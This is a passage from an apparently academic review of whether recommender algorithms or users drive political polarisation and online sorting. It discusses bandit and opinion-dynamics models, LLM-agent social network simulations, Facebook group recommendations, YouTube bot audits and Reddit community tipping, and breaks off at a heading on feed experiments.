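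*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) compares simulated social networks with and without recommendations. The simulated users were language models that wrote posts and changed their stance after reading other users' posts. Some recommenders added connections between users, and others showed individual posts to people outside the author's network. With recommendations, opinions were on average more spread out and further from neutral, by up to 0.12 on the measures used.

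This is a better test than a simulation with no baseline, but it doesn't show whether the increase came from how the recommenders chose readers or simply from more contact. The recommenders gave posts extra readers, while in the baseline only direct connections saw them. A recommender that added the same number of readers at random would separate the two explanations. Opinions in this simulation can also change, unlike those of Sarkar and Hadfield's users, so the figure of 0.12 does not predict what UCB1 does in their model.

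Results can also depend on a simulation's starting opinions. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), the same recommender brought people's opinions closer together with one starting distribution and pushed them further apart with another. Sarkar and Hadfield report their UCB1 results for only one population and one cut-off for silence.

### How sorting by side could emerge

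A small change to the model, updating n during the simulation, might allow UCB1 to discover political sides on its own. In the game, n is the share of people whom a user expects to agree with them, and a larger n makes speaking more rewarding. The simulation updates users' beliefs about how extreme each side is, but none of its six steps updates n. A supporter therefore expects the same mix of allies and opponents in every community, even one that contains only supporters.

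Suppose instead that n depended on the community, and that UCB1 could recommend either side's community to anyone. Consider a supporter at 0.6 who expects others to speak with an intensity of 0.3. With the values used earlier (α = 0.7, λ_in = 2 and λ_out = 0.5), this user would do best to stay silent in a community of only opponents and to speak as forcefully as possible in one of only supporters. UCB1 would soon learn to recommend the supporters' community, without any information about the user's politics.

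A supporter at 0.9 would speak at full intensity in both communities, because a strong enough opinion makes speaking worthwhile even among opponents. UCB1 would therefore send this person to each equally often. With these values, a reward for speaking would separate the moderates by side and leave the most extreme people mixing with their opponents, which is nearly the reverse of the usual picture of an echo chamber. If moderates learned about opponents mainly from the extremists in their community, they might still conclude that the other side was extreme.

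This variation is only a calculation for two people with assumed values, but it makes a prediction that the original model cannot. On a platform that rewards participation, people with mild opinions should comment mostly among allies, while people with strong opinions should comment among both allies and opponents. Researchers could test this with records of who comments where and a separate measure of how strong each person's opinion is.

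### Applying the model to Bluesky

Sarkar and Hadfield suggest their model helps explain differences between platforms. On Bluesky, users can choose feeds about subjects such as nature, music or science. The accounts that run these feeds have little reason to distort what people think, so Sarkar and Hadfield compare them to participatory organisations. They cite research that found low polarisation on Bluesky on most topics, with the Israel–Palestine conflict as an exception, and say this confirms the model's prediction.

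The comparison is weak because the participatory community in the model contains both sides in roughly equal numbers, whereas Salloum and colleagues found that supporters of the Trump administration are almost absent from Bluesky. Their near absence could itself explain the lack of conflict there. Sarkar and Hadfield acknowledge that a model of a single platform cannot formally account for people moving between several. The model also cannot be used to determine whether people who say little on a platform are discouraged by what they find there or prefer to talk somewhere else.

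## What changes when recommendations alter preferences

Users in Sarkar and Hadfield's simulation never change their opinions. If recommendations can change what people like or think, the algorithm learns from behaviour it has helped to produce and has no fixed preference to discover.

### The loop as an update rule

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, reduce this loop to one line. A user's opinion x lies between 0 and 1, and each recommended post has a position r on the same scale. After reading the post, the user moves a fraction a of the way towards it:

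new x = x + a(r − x)

The recommender assumes that people engage with what they agree with. It shows a post at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and a post at 0 to everyone else.

Suppose a is 0.1 and two users start at 0.55 and 0.45. The first moves to 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.595, and the second to 0.405.

| Posts read | First user | Second user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
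| 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The two users nearly agree at the start and end up at opposite extremes. Engagement from both would rise, which would look like evidence that the recommender had identified their preferences correctly.

De Pasquale and her co-authors then replace a share of the recommendations with random posts. In simulations of 100 users over 30 rounds, more random posts meant less polarisation but also less engagement. However, a small share of random posts leaves most of the gap between users' opinions. If 20% of posts are random, the average post that the first user sees is at 0.9, so that user's opinion settles around 0.9 and the second user's around 0.1, a gap of 0.8. In general, the gap settles near 1 minus the random share.

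Their measure of engagement, x multiplied by r, also fits badly with their recommender. A user at 0.3 would give a post at 0 no engagement and a post at 1 an engagement of 0.3. A platform that maximised this measure would therefore show everyone posts at 1, and everyone would end up agreeing. Multiplying x by r would work as intended on a scale from −1 to 1. Random posts lower total engagement on either scale, so the trade-off still holds.

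The rule also drives people to extremes only because the recommender has no moderate content to recommend. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) assumes that a platform maximises engagement by recommending content that exactly matches a user's opinion. The recommended position r then equals the user's opinion x, so the opinion never moves. Consistent with this, the recommender in the simulations in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* hardly changed users' opinions when it could choose among many positions. When it had only a few, adding neutral content reduced polarisation. Real platforms carry plenty of moderate posts, but fewer than they would if moderates spoke as often as everyone else.

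### Agreement, anger and persuasion

De Pasquale and her co-authors acknowledge that people may also engage with posts that offend or enrage them. If we reverse their assumption, the recommender shows a post at 0 to anyone above 0.5 and a post at 1 to everyone else. The result depends on whether we also assume that reading a post pulls people towards it or pushes them away. The table shows where a user who starts at 0.55 stands after five posts, with a still at 0.1.

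| | Posts pull readers closer | Posts push readers away |
|---|---|---|
| Users engage with agreement | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Users engage with opposition | 0.49 | 0.89 |

A recommender that angers users with opposing posts keeps their opinions near the middle if they still absorb some of what they read. If those posts only harden their views, the recommender pushes them towards the extremes faster than it would by showing them posts they agree with. Knowing what people click on is therefore not enough to predict which way their opinions will move.

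The two kinds of engagement can also overlap. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) cites earlier findings that posts hostile to the out-group receive more engagement. When such a post comes from the reader's own side, the reader can be angry at its target and agree with its author. A recommender could then get clicks from angry readers while moving them towards their own side's extreme, as in the top left of the table.

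*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) describes how users may also resist by deliberately declining some recommended posts to limit how far their opinions drift. Under some conditions, this protects them better than a fixed habit of clicking, but it requires them to notice the drift.

### Degenerate interests

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied how fast such a loop runs under different algorithms, including UCB. Their simulated user has an interest score for each item, which can be a single video or a whole category. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of a click, 1 means 73%, and 3 means 95%. Each click changes the score by a small amount δ, and each ignored recommendation changes it by the same amount in the other direction.

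If δ is 0.01, an item with a score of 1 gains 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27) = 0.0046 on average each time the user sees it. It needs roughly 280 showings to reach a score of 3. Scores tend to move away from 0, whether they start above or below it.

Jiang and colleagues define degeneracy by how far all the scores have moved from their starting values, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Interests are weakly degenerate if this distance eventually exceeds any limit, even if it later shrinks. They are strongly degenerate if the distance eventually exceeds any limit and stays above it. The researchers prove strong degeneracy for an item that the user sees infinitely often, provided that each step has a maximum size and that, on average, very high scores keep rising and very low ones keep falling.

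These results depend on clicks strengthening interest. Clicks can also weaken it, as when someone tires of a subject, and the simulation includes this case because the researchers drew each item's δ from between −0.01 and 0.01. When δ is negative, a high score falls and a low one rises, so interest keeps returning towards 0. The paper states that every item's score in the simulation heads for plus or minus infinity, but its theorem on strong degeneracy doesn't cover items with negative δ. These are only weakly degenerate, which means that their scores will eventually pass any limit, though they will do so extremely rarely.

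The main simulation had 100 items and showed the user five of them in each of 5,000 rounds. Two of the five policies had information that no real platform has. The "oracle" was given the user's exact current interests and showed the five items that interested the user most. The "optimal oracle" was given each item's δ and showed the five items with the highest values. The user's interests changed fastest under the optimal oracle, followed by the oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice.

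An accurate model speeds up degeneracy because it picks the items the user is most likely to click. The clicks raise the user's interest in those items, so the model picks them again. UCB also recommends items it has little data on, which spreads the reinforcement over more items. With 10,000 items, it needs 2,000 rounds to show each one once, and its degeneracy had not accelerated by round 5,000.

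Inaccuracy does not always protect against degeneracy, however. When the researchers added a little random noise to the oracle's scores, interests moved faster, because the noise led the oracle to recommend items with a higher δ than those it had originally ranked highest. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the process. Even purely random recommendations lead to degeneracy if the set of items is fixed, since the user sees every item repeatedly.

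As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues favour exploring at random and continuing to add items, so that no item has to appear too often. They reason that the pool must grow at least in proportion to time to rule out degeneracy. In a run of 10,000 rounds, however, UCB and random choice seemed to need only a pool that grew with the square root of time. The run was probably too short to show otherwise, because under random choice each original item would have appeared only about 130 times, which can change its score by 1.3 at most. Thompson sampling needed the faster growth, and the two oracles degenerated at every rate of growth tested.

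The difficulty for politics is that a new post may not count as a new item. A platform gains millions of posts a day, but if a user is interested in "posts that attack the other party" as a category, the pool of items may not grow at all. The simulation also follows one user whose interests in different items are independent, so liking one party cannot make that user dislike the other.

### When the audience changes

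A recommender can also change who is on the platform to respond. In another example from De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform has 495 users from one group and 505 from another. In each round, it recommends something to 40% of the first group and 50% of the second. Users who get no recommendation leave, and the newcomers who replace them come from each group in proportion to its current share. On average, the first group falls from 49.5% of users to about 26% after ten rounds, and it continues to shrink. Taste would appear to have shifted if the platform measured only its current users, even though nobody changed their mind.

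*Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (2018) shows that when rewards attract more users with the same preferences, UCB's regret grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, instead of logarithmically. Early recommendations of the weaker option can bring in people who like it, and their approval then makes it look like the better one.

*Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) models a recommender designed to make as many people as possible prefer option A to option B. The model represents the population as an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each preference. A randomly drawn ball determines each visitor's preference, which the recommender can use in choosing what to show. The urn then gains a ball of the recommended option's colour if the visitor likes the recommendation, and a ball of the other colour if not.

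In one of the paper's examples, people who prefer A like it 70% of the time and like B 10% of the time. People who prefer B like it 50% of the time and like A 30% of the time. Showing A to its supporters adds an A ball 70% of the time. Showing them B adds one 90% of the time, because they dislike B that often. For supporters of B, the figures are 30% if they see A and 50% if they see B. Showing everyone B is therefore the best way to spread the preference for A. In the long run, 83% of people prefer A under this policy, compared with 62.5% if everyone sees their favourite.

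An engagement-driven platform would have no reason to do this, because visitors would like only about 17% of the recommendations, compared with 62.5% if everyone saw their favourite. The policy suits a propagandist who doesn't need to please the audience, and it works only because a disliked recommendation pushes people to the other side. If dislike had no effect, showing B could never add an A ball, and the best policy would be to show everyone A.

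Because the urn keeps growing, each response shifts preferences less than the one before. Exploration therefore has a larger downside, since the recommender has to learn people's reactions while their preferences are easiest to change. In a second version, where a response recolours an existing ball instead of adding one, the population reaches the same final shares much sooner.

The paper also considers two competing recommenders with opposite goals, where visitors gradually come to favour the one whose recommendations they like. In one example, each recommender's best policy was to show its own option to everyone. Each became dominant among the people who already preferred its option, so users sorted themselves between platforms even though neither recommender had the goal of pleasing them.

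### Whether networks split before opinions do

Users in these models respond only to a recommender. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, 500 simulated users also follow one another, and both their opinions and their connections can change. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and only posts within 0.45 of a user's opinion can change it. A user at 0.1 who sees posts at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 ignores the last one and moves slightly towards the average of the other two. Users sometimes also unfollow someone they disagree with and follow whoever wrote a recommended post they agree with.

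Whether opinions or the network split first depends on how fast opinions change relative to how fast users change whom they follow. When opinions moved quickly, they separated into camps before the network did. When opinions moved a tenth as fast and users changed whom they followed at the same rate, the network split first. Both runs used random recommendations, so neither order requires personalisation.

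When changes in opinion and changes in connections had similar strength, recommending posts by similarity of opinion favoured an early split in the network, compared with recommending people who shared connections. In some cases where opinions changed much faster than connections, it had the opposite effect.

Without reposting, societies in which the network split first almost always reached consensus in the end, but with it a substantial share stayed divided. According to the paper, reposts disturb the slow drift towards agreement and leave groups of users stuck at slightly different opinions.

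Polarisation here means only that users gather into camps. They move only towards opinions that somebody already holds, so nobody can become more extreme than the most extreme person at the start. The model also assumes that users prefer posts they agree with. If the recommender showed users only posts from people whose opinions were far from their own, they would ignore those posts and never find a new account to follow, so the network would not split.

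### A feed that puts similar people first

These simulations assume a recommendation rule, whereas Risco and Lleonart-Anguix (2024), in *Feed for Good?*, derive one from a platform's incentives. In their model, users want to learn a fact, such as how well a vaccine works, and each starts with an imperfect estimate. They enjoy reading posts but dislike disagreement. The more they have enjoyed the feed so far, the more likely they are to keep scrolling after each post. The platform earns more the longer they scroll.

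The platform cannot see users' estimates in advance, but it knows from past data how closely any two users' errors correlate. If every error has a variance of 1 and two users' errors have a correlation of c, the expected squared difference between their estimates is 2 − 2c. This difference shrinks as c rises, so the feed that maximises engagement lists other users from most to least similar.

Similar users learn little from each other because they tend to make the same mistakes. The variance of a user's estimate starts at 1, and the last column shows how much remains after they read one post and combine it with what they already think.

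| Correlation of errors (c) | Expected disagreement | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| −0.9 | 3.8 | 0.05 |

As a platform grows, it can match each user with increasingly similar people. Risco and Lleonart-Anguix prove that learning then shrinks to nothing, because each user's feed fills with posts from people almost identical to them. Users' views stay where they started rather than moving apart, but a more varied feed would have brought them closer to the truth and to one another.

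The paper also argues that the feed is more uniform than users would enjoy, even if they cared nothing about learning. This argument seems to rest on a mistaken formula, which gives the disagreement a user expects as 1 − c². That would make someone with opposite errors (c = −0.9) as agreeable as someone with similar ones (c = 0.9). For two people with unrelated errors, the formula gives 1, but the difference between two independent estimates with a variance of 1 has a variance of 2. The formula omits the user's uncertainty about their own error, and including it makes the user's calculation match the platform's. The result about learning doesn't depend on this formula.

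If disagreement kept people scrolling, the same platform would first show readers posts from the users who disagree with them most. In this model, that feed would be the most informative possible, because readers treat an opponent's post as honest evidence. But Risco and Lleonart-Anguix themselves doubt that people would accept information from someone with completely opposite views.

### A test with real readers

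*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2025) tested a feedback loop on 1,534 people in the United States. Participants saw ten articles about the same event from outlets across the political spectrum, clicked on one, and reported whether they would like or share it. Their choices changed the ranking that later participants saw.

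In the neutral version, everyone saw the same ranking and only clicks counted. In the other version, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants had separate rankings, and an article that someone would like or share gained 101 times as much popularity as one they only clicked on. Participants in this version clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more, and mostly clicked less on centrist articles in exchange.

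The mechanism has three parts. People preferred articles from their own side. Those with extreme views said they would like or share about half the articles they clicked on, compared with 30–40% for moderates and centrists. The same article was also about twice as likely to get a click at the top of the list as at the bottom. Extreme participants therefore pushed extreme articles up the list, where moderates on their side clicked on them.

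The experiment had only three independent rankings for each topic in each version, and its settings were not subtle. It still shows that the loop can work without any change in preferences. Each participant made only one choice per topic, so their own clicks had no time to change their tastes. A platform that treated those clicks as a measure of preferences would wrongly conclude that its users had become more partisan.

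If moderates liked and shared as often as extremists, rewarding those actions would favour extreme articles much less. Some division would probably remain, since in the researchers' simulations separate rankings increased polarisation even when they gave likes and shares no extra weight.

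## Whether algorithms or users do the sorting

Participants in the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues could choose only from a given list of articles. Users of a real platform can also search, follow links from other sites and accept invitations from friends, so they may reach partisan communities whatever the recommender does. Measuring how much sorting a recommender causes therefore requires estimating which communities and sources the same users would have reached without it.

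### The missing comparison

A segregation index calculated from group membership lists cannot show how much of the sorting the recommender caused. Suppose 80 of 100 conservatives on a platform belong to conservative groups. If 75 of them would have joined such groups without the recommender, it is responsible for five of the memberships. If only 20 would have, it is responsible for 60. The membership list is the same in both cases, so the index is too.

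Counting clicks on recommendations doesn't separate the recommender's effect from what users would have done anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. The click is attributed to the recommender, but the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Such counts had suggested that recommenders generate roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue, but the true effect could be much smaller.

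The answer also depends on what would replace the recommender. A platform that stopped making personal suggestions could leave the space empty, fill it at random or list its most popular groups, and some users would find a partisan group on that list too. Switching the recommender off also would not make people leave the groups or unfollow the accounts it had already led them to. An experiment on X found lasting changes of this kind in whom people followed.

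### Facebook's extremist groups

The best-known evidence against recommenders comes from inside Facebook. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) described a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a Facebook sociologist. Lee had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups, where a small set of hyperactive users had disproportionate influence. The presentation stated that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mostly the "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover" features.

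If the 64% is a count of people who joined after clicking on a recommendation, it has the same weakness as the count of hat clicks, because some of those people would have found the groups anyway. If half of them would have, recommendations caused 32% of the joins. The share drops below 10% only if more than 84% of them would have joined anyway, which seems unlikely, especially since most of the groups were private or secret and some must have been hard to find. The count could also be too low, because people who joined through a recommendation may have invited friends, whose joins would not be included in the 64%.

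The 64% figure doesn't show that Facebook's software favoured extremist groups over others, because recommendations may have produced the same share of joins to other kinds of groups. It also doesn't show that the new members were moderates beforehand. Someone who already belonged to three extremist groups and accepted a suggestion to join a fourth would count as one more join, although their politics and the people they associated with had hardly changed.

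Facebook responded that it had learned a lot since 2016 and was "not the same company today". According to Horwitz and Seetharaman, other employees said the problem was not unique to Germany or to groups. They also report that an internal team considered suggesting a wider range of groups than people would normally encounter, but warned that its proposals might reduce engagement.

### From a ban to a return

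In October 2020, Facebook said it had temporarily stopped recommending political groups to users in the United States because of the coming election. On 27 January 2021, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the policy permanent and extended it worldwide (Reuters, 2021, *Facebook says it will permanently stop recommending political groups to users*). People could still search for political groups and invite friends to them (Alison, 2021, *Changes to Keep Facebook Groups Safe*).

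The Markup, a news organisation, recorded what Facebook showed a panel of its users. *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (January 2021) found that the site was still recommending such groups despite the ban. Trump voters received more of these recommendations than Biden voters. The recommender may have treated the two sides differently, or Trump voters may have been more active in groups and the software was responding to their behaviour.

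Facebook's own investigation confirmed the failure, according to The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021). Six days after the first article, an employee declared the problem "mitigated", though the company was still looking for its causes. Facebook later blamed "technical issues". A follow-up, *After Repeatedly Promising Not To, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021), covered the months up to June 2021 and found that Facebook had still recommended at least one group promoting a political organisation or politician to just under a third of the panel's 2,315 members.

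Since July 2022, after a series of tests, Facebook has also given comments and shares less weight worldwide when ranking political posts in its main feed, as Stepanov and Gupta (2021) explain in *Political Content in Feeds*, a running log of the policy. They report that this effectively reduced the amount of political content people saw. Political posts had therefore owed part of their reach to the weight on comments and shares, which supports the case against the algorithm. However, politics made up less than 3% of what people saw in the feed, so the change affected a small part of it.

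Meta reversed direction in January 2025, announcing that it would recommend more political content, using a "more personalized approach", according to Xinhua's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025). An earlier version of Meta's policy page, *Approach to political content*, lists the feed and video as places where Facebook may recommend political content from accounts a user does not follow. The 18 September 2025 version, *Our Approach to Political Content*, adds "Groups You Should Join", one of the two features blamed in the 2016 presentation.

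The new policy permits these recommendations but includes no figures on how common they are. The Markup's audits predate the policy. They recorded which groups Facebook suggested but did not test whether people would have joined those groups anyway. Facebook could measure that directly by withholding group suggestions from a random sample of users for several months and comparing the groups they joined with those other users joined.

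### Bots that copy real YouTube users

Outsiders can create accounts that behave like real people, although they can't withhold recommendations from Facebook's users. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used such accounts because earlier research had reached conflicting conclusions. Audits in which a bot or a volunteer followed YouTube's suggestions by a fixed rule found that the suggestions were ideologically biased, but could not show what people would choose for themselves. Studies of real viewers, which could not show what YouTube had offered, found that viewers' consumption of radical videos did not, on average, rise over time or during a session, and that it closely matched what they read and watched elsewhere.

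Hosseinmardi and colleagues selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. In 32 histories, the news videos were almost all centrist, and in the other 93 a substantial share were far-right, meaning they came from channels more than two standard deviations to the right of the average. Far-right histories made up only about 1% of the full set, so the researchers oversampled them.

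For each history, four bots logged in to separate YouTube accounts and watched the first 60 videos in order, which gave YouTube the same evidence about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The others ignored the person's choices and each followed a rule:

- always play the top suggestion in the sidebar
- play a random one of the top 30 suggestions in the sidebar
- play a random one of the top 15 suggestions on the homepage

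The four bots ended up watching similar material when they were given centrist histories. But with far-right histories, the bots that followed YouTube's suggestions watched more moderate videos than the person had, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 points, so twenty more would widen it by 0.04 to 0.06, at least half a standard deviation on the study's partisanship scale. A further experiment, with far-left viewers, gave similar results.

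The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adapt when a user's behaviour changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist history. After about 30 more videos, the sidebar looked the same as a centrist viewer's. The homepage adapted more slowly and still included a few far-right videos after 90. When the bots had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the sidebar adapted just as fast but the homepage took longer.

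Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender, if anything, has a moderating influence. Their results show that heavy far-right viewers pick more extreme videos than YouTube would pick for them. But they compared people using YouTube with bots that followed its recommendations, which doesn't show what those people would have watched with no recommender.

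The difference matters because the real viewers also saw recommendations. Suppose a sidebar lists 30 videos, three of them far-right, and a user always clicks on one of those three. A bot that picks at random will choose a far-right video only 10% of the time, so the recommendations will look moderate. But the user may have found all three videos through the sidebar. A recommender can therefore supply most of a selective user's extreme material while recommending mainly moderate videos.

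Defenders of the user-preference explanation can reply that such a selective person would probably have found the material elsewhere. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research finding that the closure of Parler, a right-wing social network, had little effect on how much conspiratorial content its users consumed, because they found it on other sites. This is good evidence about committed users but weaker evidence about people who had not yet developed a taste for such content. A viewer's first 60 videos in the study may also already reflect years of earlier recommendations.

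The results also don't apply to years before 2019, because YouTube changed its recommender that year. YouTube claimed that the change cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories came only from desktop computers.

Even a perfect audit of YouTube's videos would not settle whether algorithms or users sort people into communities. A viewer who loses interest in far-right videos can clear them from the sidebar by watching about 30 other videos, but someone who joined a far-right Facebook group stays a member until they leave, and other members can keep talking to them until then.

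### A simulated platform without personalisation

Researchers can remove personalisation completely in a simulation. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a social network whose 500 users were language models. Each had a biography that included age, religion, party and interests, based on a real respondent to a US election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the simulated users reacted to news headlines, reposted one another and decided whom to follow.

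The network divided by party. Its E–I index (the share of links between groups minus the share within them) averaged −0.84 over five runs, which means about 92% of follows were within the same political group. With two equal parties and random following, the figure would be about 50%. Larooij and Törnberg attribute the pattern to reposting. Users repost what they agree with, and their followers see the original author and may follow that account too, so the network gradually fills with like-minded connections.

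This platform recommended posts by popularity, so the paper's description of it as having no recommendation algorithm is not quite right. Half of each user's ten-post timeline came from accounts the user followed, and the other half was a non-personalised selection of heavily reposted posts from strangers. A variant that showed the strangers' posts newest first, regardless of popularity, supports the paper's conclusion better, because the partisan division did not shrink.

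Other changes also had little effect. Showing users more posts from the other party made almost no difference because they kept engaging with their own side. Hiding biographies when users decided whom to follow didn't help much either. Favouring posts that software rated as empathetic and well reasoned worked best, but it only moved the index to −0.74, which means about 87% of follows were still within the group.

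The simulation shows that sorting can occur without personalisation, but personalisation could still make it worse. The simulation can't show by how much, because no version favoured posts from a user's own side. There was also little room for an increase, since 92% of follows were already within the group.

The simulated users may also be more partisan than real people. If a language model is prompted to play a Republican who likes fishing, the party might influence its behavior more than the fishing does. Larooij and Törnberg found the same pattern with two other language models, but all three could share this tendency.

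A later test gives the method some support. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) placed 13,835 simulated users in a copy of X and tried several ways to increase their exposure to verified news. Adding news posts to feeds increased engagement with news, as it had in a comparable study of people. But the simulation ran for only 20 steps, and reacting to a news post is a simpler decision than choosing whom to follow over months.

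*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) reached a different result by comparing a neutral platform with two that curate what users see. In one version of the model, posts too far from a user's opinion push the user further away. On the neutral platform, opinions became as polarised as the model allows, but users' connections showed no political pattern. On both curated platforms, almost all connections linked like-minded people, with an assortativity of 0.9 to 1.0. In this model, the recommender causes the sorting, but removing it doesn't prevent polarisation.

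### How mixed communities tip

Larooij and Törnberg's simulated users follow individual accounts, whereas forum members share one space. This distinction is important in Törnberg's (2025) *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*. Unfollowing an account on X has little effect on other people's feeds, but leaving a forum changes its membership for everyone who stays, which may prompt others to leave.

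The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed in 1971 that neighbourhoods can become almost completely segregated even if residents are content when only 30% of their neighbours resemble them. *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026) applies it to 2,000 simulated users in 20 online communities. Each user has one of two fixed opinions. In each round, each user meets ten random members of their community and moves to another community at random if too few of the ten agree with them.

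If users leave only when none of the ten people they meet agrees with them, the communities remain mixed. If they also leave when only one agrees, the communities become almost completely segregated within 50 rounds. The table uses the second rule to show why. Its last column shows what happens if an algorithm ensures that at least one of the ten agrees with the user.

| Split in the community | Chance that a majority member leaves | Chance that a minority member leaves | The same, with one ally guaranteed |
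|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 60–40 | 0.2% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| 70–30 | 0.01% | 15% | 4.0% |
| 80–20 | under 0.001% | 38% | 13% |

In an evenly split community, hardly anyone leaves. But once chance produces a 60–40 split, members of the minority are more than 25 times as likely to leave as members of the majority. Their departure makes the split more unequal, which drives out more of the minority.

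Personalisation slows this process. Minority members leave much less often at every stage when they are guaranteed one ally, and nobody leaves when guaranteed two, because under the rule users leave only if they have at most one ally. Törnberg found that stronger filtering sharply reduced segregation, even when he measured it by whom users encountered after filtering. He also warns that showing people more of the other side could backfire by making them feel isolated.

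This result arises because the algorithm chooses whom people encounter inside a community but has no influence on where they go when they leave. Facebook's "Groups You Should Join", by contrast, influences which communities people join. Törnberg expects that segregation would be even stronger if departing users looked for congenial communities, and a recommender could help them find those communities. The same platform might therefore slow sorting by how it ranks posts within groups and speed it up by which groups it suggests.

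The model also makes it harder to say whether algorithms or users are to blame. Users decide for themselves to leave, and they do dislike being almost alone. But the segregation is much greater than their preferences require, since none of them wants a uniform community and all of them would have stayed in an evenly mixed one if they had met two allies in ten.

Whole platforms could tip in a similar way. *Tiebout Meets Schelling Online* (Lynham and Neary, 2021) models two groups choosing between two platforms, one of which has better features. People like being with their own group and dislike sharing a platform with the other. Whether a platform tips depends on the number of people in each group as well as the ratio between them, so a group may leave even when the ratio has moved in its favour.

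For example, suppose each ally on a platform adds 1 point to its value for a user and each opponent subtracts half a point. With 100 of each, the platform is worth 50 points. If it shrinks to 60 allies and 50 opponents, the ratio of allies to opponents improves, but the value falls to 35, and the user would now prefer a rival platform worth 40. This move happens without a recommender, but a recommender that brought back lost allies could prevent it.

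Törnberg looked for evidence of the exit mechanism in r/MensRights, a Reddit forum that became more uniform and more hostile to feminism in the early 2010s. Using comments from 2008 to 2015, he measured how far each user's language was from the forum's average in a given month. Among the quarter of users closest to the average, 13.5% stopped posting for at least six months, compared with 20.0% of the quarter furthest from it.

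This fits the model only loosely. Users whose language was unusual may have disagreed with the others, or they may have written about different subjects and lost interest. Some may have left Reddit altogether. The difference in exit rates is also modest. In the model, a member of a 20% minority is about eight times as likely to leave as a member of a 40% minority, while in r/MensRights the most distant users were about one and a half times as likely to leave as the closest. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a weak tendency to leave would make a rapid cascade less likely. Real users can also belong to many forums at once, so they have less reason to leave one to find allies.

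### Votes and replies as rewards

Users may also learn for themselves where they are welcome. In *Home Is Where the Up-Votes Are*, Das and Lavoie (2014) studied 174,783 posts and comments by 1,696 Reddit users. People who received more replies in a community were more likely to take part there again.

Das and Lavoie explain this with a learning rule that resembles a bandit algorithm, except that the user does the learning. Each user has a number for their inclination to post in each community, and chooses a community with probability proportional to its number. After each post, all the numbers shrink a little so that old experiences matter less. The chosen community's number then rises by an amount that depends on the votes and replies the post received. A small adjustment keeps users from settling permanently on one community.

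Suppose a user starts with an inclination of 10 towards each of two forums and posts in the first. If both inclinations then shrink by 10% and the response to the post adds 3 to the first, they become 12 and 9, and the user's chance of choosing the first forum next time rises from 50% to 57%. When Das and Lavoie tested the full rule on real data, it predicted where people would post next significantly better than methods that ignored this learning.

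If members of a political forum upvote people who agree with them, the rule will sort users by side without any recommender. This is an inference, because the study did not examine politics. Its data also can't prove that the replies caused people to return. Someone who cares about a subject may write better comments, get more replies and come back because of that interest.

Votes reflect Reddit's design as well as users' choices. Reddit decided to display votes and uses them to rank posts, and a comment that few people see can't get many votes. Someone who leaves a forum after being ignored may have been unpopular, or the ranking may have hidden what they wrote.

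A temporary boost can have lasting effects on a community. Das and Lavoie simulated new communities in which a few committed users posted, voted and replied for 200 rounds and then stopped. Some of these communities failed, but others had by then attracted enough ordinary users to keep growing. A recommender that briefly promoted a partisan group could start the same process. A researcher who studied the group later would find members rewarding one another with votes and replies, and might conclude that the recommender had played no part in its growth.

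## Whether algorithmic feeds change political attitudes

To find out whether feeds change what people think as well as where they talk, researchers randomly assign users to different feeds and later ask them all the same questions. They usually report the difference in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A shift of 0.1 s.d. would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

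### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

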